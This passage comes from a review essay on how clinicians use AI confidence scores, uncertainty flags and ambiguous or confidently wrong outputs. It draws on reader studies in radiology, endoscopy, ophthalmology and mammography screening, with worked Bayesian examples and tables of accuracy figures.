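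In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists in Munich saw the AI's certainty as an explicit percentage, whereas the endoscopists never saw a number. The radiologists classified 200 BI-RADS 4 breast lesions, which look suspicious enough to need a biopsy, from cropped mammograms. About half were malignant. Six weeks later, they repeated the task and then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI most, followed by its classification and certainty. They could keep or change their answer after each step.

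The radiologists' accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.3% with the heatmap alone, but reached 77.8% with all the information. The AI was no better than the radiologists. Its sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 70% amount to about 73% accuracy on these lesions. An adviser of equal skill can still help if it makes different mistakes and the person can tell when to follow its advice.

All four radiologists reported that the AI's stated certainty affected their trust and their willingness to change an answer. They said they revised their answers when the certainty was 70–80% and the heatmap was plausible. That threshold is reasonable if the percentages were calibrated, because an AI output would then become more reliable than the average radiologist at about 75% certainty.

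But people often describe their own decisions inaccurately, and Jungmann and colleagues do not report how often the radiologists revised at each level of certainty. The radiologists received the classification and the certainty together, so we can't credit the improvement to the certainty alone. They also changed few answers, about 21 each out of 400 opportunities, and more than a third of those changes were for the worse.

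The repeat reading shows roughly how much opinions shift without AI. Agreement between a radiologist's first and second readings ranged from 0.31 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If endoscopists are nearly as inconsistent, a fair number of the switches Reverberi and colleagues counted had little to do with the AI.

### Uncertain probabilities on chest radiographs

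A much larger experiment casts doubt on how well clinicians combine their own opinion with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared 227 radiologists with the Bayesian ideal. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an academic system from 2019, gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and recommended whether to follow up.

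Most of these findings have no definitive test, so "right" here means agreeing with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which the researchers used as the reference standard. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (an area of lung that looks abnormally white) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to the clinical history did improve their accuracy.

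The average combines gains and losses that depended on the AI's confidence. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, which was a confident prediction that the finding was absent. When the probability was in the middle of the range, they made more wrong decisions with the AI than without it. The AI also helped radiologists when they had been unsure themselves, but did harm when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

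Someone who used Bayes' rule correctly would not get worse on average from extra information, because they would give an uninformative prediction no weight. To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the rule with adjustable weights:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

A Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1. The researchers call it automation bias when *b* is larger than *d*, which means the person gives the AI too much weight, and automation neglect when *b* is smaller and the person gives it too little. In the breast lesion example, a radiologist with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 would go from 60% to 87% after seeing "cancer" at 95% confidence, while a Bayesian would go to 97%.

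The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI too little weight. This alone would have been harmless, because they would still have moved in the right direction while using only part of the AI's information. But they also made the second mistake described earlier, treating the AI's output as independent of their own reading, which can make a decision worse.

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist notices a faint shadow, looks at it carefully and puts the probability of disease at 10%, the average for these patients. The AI responds to the same shadow and gives 40%. If the two opinions were independent, the likelihood ratio of 6 from the earlier example would apply, and the radiologist should also move to 40%. But the radiologist has already considered the shadow, so the increase should be much smaller. Even a radiologist who gave the AI half the weight of an independent opinion would move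 to 21%, and might order a needless follow-up.

Unfamiliarity with the AI doesn't seem to explain the problem. The radiologists studied its record and saw 50 examples before they began, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

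Their results seem to conflict with those of Reverberi and colleagues, whose endoscopists did improve. The tasks and AI systems were different, but the display may also have contributed to the difference in results. When the AI in the colonoscopy study was unsure, endoscopists often saw "no-prediction", which gave them no answer to move toward, whereas the radiologists saw a number such as 40% and moved toward it. If this explanation is right, withholding a doubtful output may work better than flagging it as uncertain, though neither experiment tested that directly.

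Some radiologists combined the information better than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 and measured how well each one's average confidence matched their accuracy without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI. That is sizeable next to the average gain of 0.52 points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. (Martin counted yes-or-no accuracy on 15 findings, a different measure from the one on which Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement.)

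People who know how often they are wrong also tend to be better at deciding when to defer. This makes sense, but it is only an association, and it depends on how calibration is measured. When Martin used the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy bin by bin, the estimate fell to 0.36 points, a result that could easily be due to chance.

### When the confidence is misplaced

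A wrong confidence level does more harm the more closely a clinician follows it. Suppose the "95%" outputs in the Bayesian example are right only 70% of the time. The radiologist who was 90% sure of cancer sees "benign" at 95% confidence and, following Bayes' rule, drops to 32%. With the true figure, they would have dropped only to 79% and kept the diagnosis.

Some confident outputs will be wrong even when calibration is good. In the colonoscopy study, the AI was rarely wrong when endoscopists perceived its confidence as high or very high, but these outputs were very common. The published figures imply that they included about 65% of the AI's wrong diagnoses. When endoscopists initially disagreed with one of these confident outputs, they switched to it about 85% of the time, but the study doesn't report separate rates for right and wrong outputs. Endoscopists may have switched less often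 when the AI was wrong, because the image gave them reason to doubt it.

An online experiment published in 2024 came closer to testing misplaced confidence, because its researchers set the AI's stated confidence at random, whether or not its advice was right. The 220 participants were American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest radiographs and then saw simulated AI advice, which was right on six cases and wrong on two. The stated confidence was either low (65–79%) or high (80–94%). Some physicians also saw a box around the relevant part of the image, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison.

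When the advice was correct, the effect of confidence depended on the physician's specialty and the type of explanation. Non-radiologists did better with the box than with the comparison image, but only when confidence was high. Radiologists did better with the box only when confidence was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were easily swayed by a box shown with high confidence, and that radiologists distrusted a comparison image shown with low confidence. A pattern this complicated is hard to establish with one experiment. High confidence also came with tighter boxes and more typical examples, so the percentage itself may not have caused these differences.

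The physicians considered advice for about 19 seconds when it came with a box and 23 seconds when it came with a comparison image. They were also quicker to agree with advice that came with a box. Both differences held whether the advice was right or wrong. The main results show no separate effect of the confidence level on how long physicians considered the advice or how quickly they agreed with it. The confidence level also had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice or how sure they felt of their diagnosis.

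When the advice was wrong, physicians still reached the right diagnosis in 107 of 429 readings, a catch rate of 25%. Their wrongful override rate was 11%. If they had relied heavily on the confidence percentage, they should have caught fewer errors when it was high, but the main results include no such effect. Such an effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because each physician saw only two wrong outputs. The lowest percentage was 65%, which still presented the advice as more likely right than wrong, so the experiment can't show how physicians would treat an output marked as unreliable.

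Language models add another signal, a fluent explanation, which they can give whether or not the answer is right. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers a 2026 study from Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from a language model. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right on 76% of cases, while the older GPT-4o, given the images, was right on 27%. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a vendor's account of the same study, readers worked first unaided and then with help from one of the two models, chosen at random.

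Higher model confidence was associated with what the researchers call adequate interaction between reader and model (odds ratio 3.82), though less strongly among expert readers. If "adequate" means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, this doesn't show that readers used the confidence level. A reader who accepted every suggestion would also do better when the model was confident, as long as the model was right more often in those cases.

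The results for the models' written explanations are more worrying. Readers were less likely to reject a right suggestion when it came with a good explanation (odds ratio 0.79), but also more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking tumour of the lung's lining for a cancer of the soft tissue and explained its answer persuasively, and four of five readers accepted it. Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting wrong suggestions (0.54). Readers who were more confident in their own answer were also less likely to accept them, but the difference was smaller (0.80).

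It is therefore still uncertain how much stated confidence changes decisions. The switching rates of 28% and 89% among endoscopists are probably near the upper end of the possible effect, since the endoscopists judged the AI's confidence themselves and may have done so after making up their minds. The experiment with random percentages suggests that a percentage alone has a much smaller effect, at least between 65% and 94%. Clinicians are probably more likely to follow wrong advice when it is stated confidently, because they can't tell from the confidence level that it is misplaced. Expertise helped the readers in Seoul resist wrong suggestions, but expert endoscopists lost more accuracy to wrong advice than their less experienced colleagues did.

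## Diagnostic accuracy when the AI's output is ambiguous

A clinician who sees an uncertainty flag learns that the AI's answer may be wrong, but not what the right answer is. Rejecting a wrong answer settles a yes/no question, but if an eye scan could show any of ten conditions, nine remain after the clinician rejects one. The clinician also has to decide whether to reject the AI's answer, because many flagged outputs are right.

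The evidence on accuracy again comes mostly from studies with related designs. In one experiment, the AI often split its probability among several diagnoses. In a simulation, the AI's uncertain cases went to physicians, and a video study recorded whether the AI's marking was steady or kept disappearing. All three studies used AI systems from before 2025.

### When a flag can raise accuracy

A flag changes accuracy by raising the catch rate, the wrongful override rate or both. If a share *w* of flagged outputs is wrong, then on flagged cases

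change in accuracy = *w* × (rise in catch rate) − (1 − *w*) × (rise in wrongful override rate)

In the 1,000-case example, 70 of the 200 flagged outputs are wrong, so *w* is 0.35. Suppose that without flags clinicians have a catch rate of 25% and a wrongful override rate of 11%, as in the online experiment with simulated advice on chest radiographs. If flags raise the catch rate to 45%, 14 more patients get the right diagnosis. But if clinicians also grow more suspicious of right outputs and the override rate rises to 20%, about 12 patients lose a right diagnosis, leaving a net gain of two. With an override rate of 25%, there would be a net loss of four. In this example, the catch rate has to rise nearly twice as much as the override rate for flags to improve accuracy overall.

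A clinician could also ignore every flagged output and read those cases without the AI's help. Compared with accepting them all, this improves accuracy only if the clinician is right on more than 65% of flagged cases, which is the AI's accuracy on them. Being right on 80% of all cases doesn't guarantee this, because flagged cases are often hard for people too.

An uncertainty flag can raise accuracy only if the clinician has information or skill that the AI lacks on that case. The information might be an earlier scan, a symptom or the result of a further test. Whether the clinician can do better also depends on why the AI is unsure. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. A radiologist who knows a rare disease well can make up for a gap in the AI's training, but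 can't see detail that is missing from a blurred image.

*Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* (2026) reports both kinds of uncertainty for an AI that assesses cysts in the pancreas. When the AI kept only its most confident cases and deferred the rest to human review, its accuracy approached 100%, so the uncertainty scores were good at picking out its errors. But this figure excludes the deferred cases, and the benefit to patients also depends on how well people assess those. The deferred cases matter a great deal because uncertainty was higher for high-risk lesions.

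Some clinicians would do worse if they fell back on their own judgment whenever the AI flagged uncertainty. In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* (2025), four physicians who were not eye specialists screened photographs of the retina. Their average accuracy was 43.9% alone and 64.7% with AI. With AI, 751 readings improved and 189 got worse. For these physicians, an AI output with a 55% chance of being right would probably still be more accurate than their own answer.

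### Radiographs that left the AI unsure

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) suggests that specialists can be more accurate than an AI on cases where the AI is unsure. The study used 414 chest radiographs from 115 patients with respiratory failure at the University of Michigan. Nine physicians, most of them lung and critical care specialists, looked for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition that kills about 40% of patients and that physicians often miss. They rated each radiograph they reviewed from 1 (certainly not ARDS) to 8 (certainly ARDS). The study converted the AI's probabilities to the same scale and counted ratings in the middle as unsure, which for the AI meant a probability between about 36% and 64%.

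| Radiographs | Share of all | Physicians right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80.8% | 84.7% |
| AI unsure | 20.8% | 69.8% | 59.6% |
| Physician unsure | 5.6% | 62.6% | 79.4% |
| Physicians disagreed with each other | 25% | 70.2% | 67.8% |

The AI was more accurate overall, but the physicians were ten percentage points more accurate on radiographs for which the AI's confidence was low. They had almost no advantage on radiographs that their colleagues disagreed about, so the AI's confidence score was a better guide than the difficulty of the image to when a physician was likely to be more accurate.

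Farzaneh and colleagues then calculated what would happen if physicians decided the AI's uncertain cases and the AI decided the rest. Accuracy was 86.9%, about two points above the AI alone, as expected from the physicians' ten-point advantage on that fifth of the radiographs. When the AI instead decided only the cases that left the physician unsure, accuracy was 82.4%. The AI had few chances to correct physicians because they were rarely unsure, and a few were confident far more often than their accuracy justified.

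Ahmadinejad and colleagues included a similar reverse arrangement in their 2026 mammography study, in which the AI settled the cases that radiologists had marked as uncertain. The four junior radiologists did better with AI than without it in this arrangement and in every other one tested. This may simply be because an AI can improve on less experienced readers' judgments in more cases.

The physicians' ten-point advantage is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (62.3% to 76.7% for physicians and 49.8% to 69.5% for the AI). The physicians also had each patient's clinical information, while the AI had only the image. Clinicians normally have such information, so this doesn't undermine the result, but the physicians may have done better because of it rather than because of their skill with images. The reference standard was the majority opinion of the other physicians who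 reviewed the radiograph. On an unclear image, physicians trained in similar ways may agree with each other more than with an AI, whether or not they are right.

Above all, the physicians made their judgments without seeing the AI's output. With an uncertainty flag, a physician would see a doubtful answer such as "ARDS, 55%" before deciding. Some of the ten points could be lost if that answer drew physicians toward it, as middling probabilities seem to have done in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The result is better evidence for handing uncertain cases to physicians, ideally with the AI's answer hidden, than for showing them a flagged answer.

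### Retinal scans at Moorfields

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, showed clinicians an AI's ambiguous outputs. They recruited 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, half with more experience of retinal clinics and half with less. None had used the AI before. The researchers collected the data in July and August 2021, according to their data set's record (2024).

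Each optometrist diagnosed 30 cases from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to make cross-sectional images of the retina, choosing from ten diagnoses for each case. They could scroll through 128 slices per scan and also saw a colour photograph of the retina, the patient's age and sex, and a measure of eyesight. They diagnosed ten cases without AI. For another ten, they saw a bar chart of the AI's probability for each diagnosis. For the remaining ten, they also saw the AI's segmentation, a coloured overlay marking features such as fluid or scar tissue on every slice. The reference standard was the diagnosis an ophthalmologist had made after examining the patient in person.

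The researchers chose cases that were difficult for the AI. Its output was ambiguous in 40% of them, meaning that it gave a high probability to more than one diagnosis, and wrong in 20%. Both are much rarer in ordinary use. The optometrists did not know how accurate the AI was, and no label marked an ambiguous output as unreliable, so they had to notice the competing bars themselves.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and segmentation |
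|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all cases | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| Right answers where the AI was right | – | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| Right answers where the AI was wrong | – | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Wrong answers that repeated the AI's mistake | – | 58 of 65 | 53 of 60 |

Optometrists were less accurate with the AI than without it, and least accurate when they saw the most information. Experience did not significantly affect accuracy, but more experienced optometrists were more confident in their answers and trusted the AI less. Seeing many ambiguous outputs did not measurably lower the optometrists' confidence in their own diagnoses.

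### Ambiguous outputs or wrong ones

The published counts suggest that wrong AI outputs, more than ambiguous ones, confused the optometrists. Carmichael and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for ambiguous cases in the main text. They selected only 20% of the AI's diagnoses as wrong, but they count 30% as wrong in the results. The most likely explanation is that, in each set of ten, one of the four ambiguous outputs gave the highest probability to a wrong diagnosis and the other three gave it to the right one.

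If so, ambiguity did little harm in those three cases, at least when the optometrists saw only the bar chart. They gave 11 wrong answers across all seven cases in which the AI was right. Even if all 11 came from the three ambiguous cases, the optometrists would still have answered 79 of 90 (88%) correctly in those cases.

If the sets were as well matched as the researchers intended, the drop from 242 to 224 right answers can also be divided among the cases. The optometrists could have given at most 210 right answers on the seven matching cases without AI, and they gave 199 when they saw the AI's diagnosis. These cases therefore account for at most 11 of the 18 lost answers, and the three cases with wrong AI diagnoses account for at least seven. If the optometrists did about as well on the seven easier cases with and without AI, roughly all 18 were lost on the cases with wrong outputs. One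 of the three wrong outputs may also have been ambiguous, so ambiguity could still have contributed.

The 58 repeated mistakes suggest that optometrists adopted the AI's errors, but this can't explain all of them. A misleading feature in a scan can lead a person and an AI to the same wrong diagnosis independently. A specialist judged the OCT scan ambiguous in half of the study's cases. In those cases, an optometrist has no obvious advantage over the AI, and even an explicit uncertainty flag might not have helped much.

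The overall drop is uncertain. The difference between no AI and the AI's diagnosis was borderline (*p* = 0.049), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out three cases of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina. Many people have traces of this tissue that need no treatment. An ophthalmologist would usually call such an eye normal, but an optometrist who diagnoses a membrane isn't exactly wrong. A reference standard with one right answer per case works worst on ambiguous cases, which matter most here.

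The comparison also has a design weakness. The order of the three conditions varied between optometrists, but each scan apparently always appeared in the same condition. The differences therefore come from comparing different patients' scans, which the researchers matched for diagnosis and difficulty. With only ten scans per condition, one unusual scan can move the average by several points.

Optometrists gave 20 fewer correct answers with the overlay than without it, and two scans account for 16 of those. In one, the AI diagnosed a normal eye, but the overlay marked small areas of membrane, and seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane. Twenty-three agreed that the eye was normal, compared with 29 for the matching scan without an overlay. In the other, the AI correctly diagnosed dry macular degeneration, but the overlay marked possible pockets of fluid, a sign of the wet form of the disease,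 and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form. Nineteen gave the correct answer, compared with 29 for the matching scan without an overlay.

Much like a needless flag, the overlay gave optometrists a reason to doubt a correct diagnosis. Their wrongful override rate was 17% with the overlay and 5% without it, while their catch rate was only slightly higher, at 33% compared with 28%. By the formula above, they gained five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost 25 where it was right. They still reported more trust in the AI with the overlay, so trust ratings would not have revealed the problem.

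The experiment doesn't show whether the optometrists looked longer at ambiguous outputs. They worked online in their own time and took between 16 minutes and three hours to finish. The researchers suspected that some had been doing other things as well, and did not analyse the times further.

In later work, some of the same researchers mainly studied whether remote review by hospital specialists improves referrals from UK optometrists (Aristidou, Soomro and colleagues, 2025, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*). They also measured an AI's accuracy, but not how optometrists respond when the AI is unsure.

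### Unstable output in Barrett's oesophagus

Unsteady output on video can also show an AI's uncertainty, as the wavering label did in the colonoscopy study. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The researchers reanalysed an earlier trial in which 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, assessed 96 videos with and without AI. The AI laid a heatmap over areas it classified as suspicious. The researchers called the output stable if the heatmap stayed on screen for more than three seconds without a break, and unstable if it kept returning to the same place for more than three seconds in total.

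With AI, the endoscopists corrected 91 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 31 correct ones. The AI's output was stable in 82.2% of the changes for the better, but in only 37.5% of the changes for the worse, and it was unstable in another 45.8% of the latter.

These figures fit the idea that unstable output leads endoscopists to wrong answers. But, as with the language models in the Seoul study, following the AI every time would produce a similar pattern if its stable output was right more often. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often endoscopists changed their answers for each kind of output, including all the videos on which they kept their first answer. The percentages for the harmful changes also seem to come from about 24 cases, and Roser and colleagues say they would need a larger sample to understand the link between unstable predictions and the endoscopists' uncertainty.

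Their full counts are more informative about what a flag could achieve. The table groups 1,034 decisions by whether the AI was right.

| AI's output | Decisions | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 880 | 640 (73%) | 715 (81%) |
| Wrong | 154 | 70 (45%) | 55 (36%) |

When the AI was wrong, endoscopists were right 45% of the time without it and 36% of the time with it. A flag that marked only the AI's 154 wrong outputs, and made endoscopists ignore them all, would therefore have led to about 15 more correct diagnoses. But endoscopists also gave 165 wrong answers when the AI was right. Some told the researchers that the AI's suggestion "did not feel right". A flag that encouraged more of this doubt could easily lead to more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

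The AI alone was right in 85% of these decisions, and the endoscopists who used it were right in 74%. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) also reports that the AI alone did better than the clinicians who used it, in this case 87 optometrists deciding which patients to refer for glaucoma. When an AI is this much better on average, a flag has to pick out the minority of cases in which the clinician does better. There may have been few such cases in the Barrett's study. Most of the endoscopists were wrong on ten of the 96 videos. When those ten showed cancer or its precursors, the heatmap was often unstable or the disease hard to see. The AI and the endoscopists seem to have had trouble with some of the same lesions.

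### Reader studies since 2025

Recent reader studies have mostly tested displays that offer more than a warning. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Keane and Weng, 2025) reports on ophthalmologists who wrote down their possible diagnoses, read the output of AMIE, a diagnostic AI from Google, and then revised their answers. Their answers improved even when AMIE's first choice was worse than their own. The researchers suggest that its structured reasoning helped them reorder their own lists rather than adopt its answer. An ambiguous output can help in the same way if it includes the right diagnosis among its candidates, because it gives the clinician something specific to check, which a bare "low confidence" label does not.

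Explanations can also direct the clinician to relevant evidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI explained its answer in dermatological terms than when it gave the answer alone. Eye tracking showed more fixations when the dermatologists disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex. Clinicians therefore seem to look more closely when they disagree with the AI, even if it hasn't flagged uncertainty, though a complex lesion could cause both the disagreement and the closer looking.

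Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, came closer to testing displayed uncertainty. Six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors of the study, looked for early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They worked without AI, then with its classification and confidence, and finally with boxes around the regions that had influenced it most. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on a quarter of them. With the boxes, accuracy on mild disease improved by 17.5% and screening took about 25% less time. But an AI isn't necessarily uncertain when the disease is mild, since it can miss a faint lesion with full confidence. The main results therefore don't show what the ophthalmologists did when the displayed confidence was low.

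Which clinicians could benefit from a flag on ambiguous outputs probably depends on their skill. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a retinal AI whose users first made a preliminary diagnosis. When their diagnosis conflicted with the AI's top prediction, trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions and experts changed 42.6%. Trainees therefore have more to gain from a warning that stops them from following a wrong output, but they are less likely to know the right answer once they stop. For them, a flag might work better as an instruction to ask a senior colleague.

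Studies that send only the AI's uncertain cases to specialists can still leave the most ambiguous ones out of their scoring. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) describes a system that left ophthalmologists 7% to 17% of images to review, depending on the disease and the reader. The researchers scored each of three readers against the other two and dropped any image on which those two disagreed. For age-related macular degeneration, this removed 423 to 803 of the 6,904 images. If the AI was also unsure about many of those images, the scores omit some of the cases where a flag would matter most.

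## Unflagged cases that the AI gets confidently wrong

Two claims about confident errors (wrong outputs with no flag) are easy to confuse. The first is that clinicians miss more when an AI is confidently wrong than they would without AI. The second is that flags make them miss even more, because clinicians who are used to seeing doubtful cases flagged check the unflagged ones less than they would if the same AI flagged nothing.

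Several studies, mostly in mammography, support the first claim, although clinicians in some other experiments resisted wrong advice better. None of the studies below tests the second claim, because none shows clinicians the same AI with and without flags.

### Two claims about complacency

The 1,000-case example contained 30 confident errors. Suppose clinicians would diagnose 21 of those 30 patients correctly without AI, but only 12 with an AI that never flags anything, which would make the first claim true. The table shows three possible outcomes of adding flags to this AI.

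| Effect of adding flags | Right without AI | Right with AI, no flags | Right with AI and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians check unflagged cases less | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| No change on unflagged cases | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Clinicians check unflagged cases more | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The second claim is true only in the first row. But a study that compared clinicians working without AI to clinicians using the AI with flags would find a drop in all three rows, and researchers might wrongly blame the flags. Comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones doesn't solve this either, because the AI flags cases that differ from the rest.

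As with reading times, researchers can test the second claim only by showing clinicians the same AI outputs with and without the flags. They should score the same 30 patients both times and score the AI's other 70 errors separately, because only those carry a warning when the flags are shown.

Flags could make clinicians trust the AI's unflagged answers more or less. A clinician may treat a missing flag as clearance, but one who sees 200 flags in 1,000 cases is also reminded every few patients that the AI makes mistakes. The alarm experiments with students and pilots support both possibilities, since frequent false alarms made people rely less on a silent alarm in one study and apparently more in another.

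### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

The first claim is older than today's AI. Hospitals began using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, long before deep learning. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues studied how CAD affected readers' detection of cancers it had left unmarked. *The message matters*, a later paper on how CAD presents its results, reports that such research has found that readers miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but miss more than they would without it when it marks nothing or marks the wrong place.

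In *Automation bias in action*, published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues looked for the same effect using a current commercial AI and an eye tracker. Ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with the AI's prompts on screen. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, as judged by biopsy results or three years of follow-up.

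| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 women without cancer, with a false prompt | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers without AI and only five or six with it. On these cases readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot), at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. Fixations were slightly shorter as well, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56, but Taib and colleagues report this for the false prompts. (AuntMinnie attributes it to the missed cancers.)

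According to Hall, the researchers think readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so overlooked the cancer. Reduced searching may be part of the explanation, but the change was tiny, about 11 fixations instead of 12 over a 25-second reading, while the typical reader missed nearly half the cancers they had found before. Some readers may well have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often readers' eyes landed on the cancers they missed.

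*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study, suggests that where radiologists look may matter more than how long they look. Radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas of the mammogram and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately overall. Hall (2025) reports that the study had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that reading time did not change. This shift in attention is efficient when the AI points to the right area, but it leaves less time for a cancer elsewhere. The effect may depend on the type of image, because readers in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest radiographs, took longer when the software's marks were on screen.

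### Fewer searches or fewer recalls

When the AI put a false prompt on the image, readers recalled fewer healthy women for further tests than they did without AI. This complicates the explanation that readers simply followed the AI, because they would then have recalled more. With AI, readers were therefore less willing to recall women, whether or not the women had cancer, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity even if readers search just as carefully.

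Low suspicion scores could have had this effect, since some prompts marked a spot as only mildly suspicious. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall on this image without AI, and only two did so with it. Although such prompts were false positives, they may have reassured readers more than they alarmed them.

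The fixed order of the two sessions is another possible cause. Everyone read without AI first, and no group read the images twice without it, so the study can't show how much readers would have changed on a second reading without AI. Practice alone is unlikely to lower experienced readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points, but it could have contributed to the drop if they had become more cautious about recalling women.

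An earlier Swedish study points to the same shift. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 screening exams from 2010 to 2013, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each exam, and if either was suspicious, two of the three discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They did this first without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI from Lunit, whose software Taib and colleagues also used.

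| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists' results moved closer to the AI's own on both measures. Their sensitivity fell by 7% in relative terms. They missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed, while the number of healthy women they recalled fell from 124 to 53. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift, in which one kind of error falls as the other rises, from a second form of automation bias, in which people make more errors of every kind because they rely on wrong advice. The first form can be useful if the AI balances the two kinds of error better than the radiologist does.

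The two studies are probably more consistent than a 7% drop and a 32-point drop suggest. The Swedish figure covers all 379 cancers, including the 261 that the AI detected. If all 39 lost cancers were among the 118 that the AI missed, the radiologists lost about a third of that group, before counting any gains. Overall sensitivity can therefore fall modestly even when sensitivity falls sharply on the cases that the AI gets confidently wrong.

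Radiologists changed their minds mainly when they had been only mildly suspicious. In the first session, they rated 416 positive readings 3 on a scale from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant), and with AI they changed 161 of those (39%) to negative. They changed only 7 of the 156 positive readings they had rated 4 or 5. In total, 168 readings changed from positive to negative and only six changed the other way. Borderline readings are the most likely to change on any second look, but chance alone would produce changes in both directions.

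Of the 168 changes, 57 (about a third) were wrong. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' counts only weakly support their claim that AI errors more often led radiologists to drop their suspicion when the signs of cancer were subtle. The first reader dropped 29% of suspicions involving distorted breast tissue and 8% of those involving calcium deposits. But 23 of the 29 changes for distorted tissue were right, compared with three of the eight for calcium deposits.

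Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, or 38%. Readers may have checked less, but they may also have been faster because they had seen the same images before or because the AI made easy cases quicker to read. In the study by Taib and colleagues, reading time instead rose with the number of prompts, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

### How far the mammography results apply to flags

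Neither mammography study resembles ordinary screening. In the study by Taib and colleagues, two thirds of the women had cancer and the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Readers who noticed so many errors may have trusted the AI less than they would at work, so the real effect could be larger. But Hall notes that they also had little experience of reading with AI, and they may learn its weaknesses with time. Only six cases were healthy women whom the AI correctly left unmarked, which is too few to show whether readers searched less on every unmarked image or only on those with a cancer.

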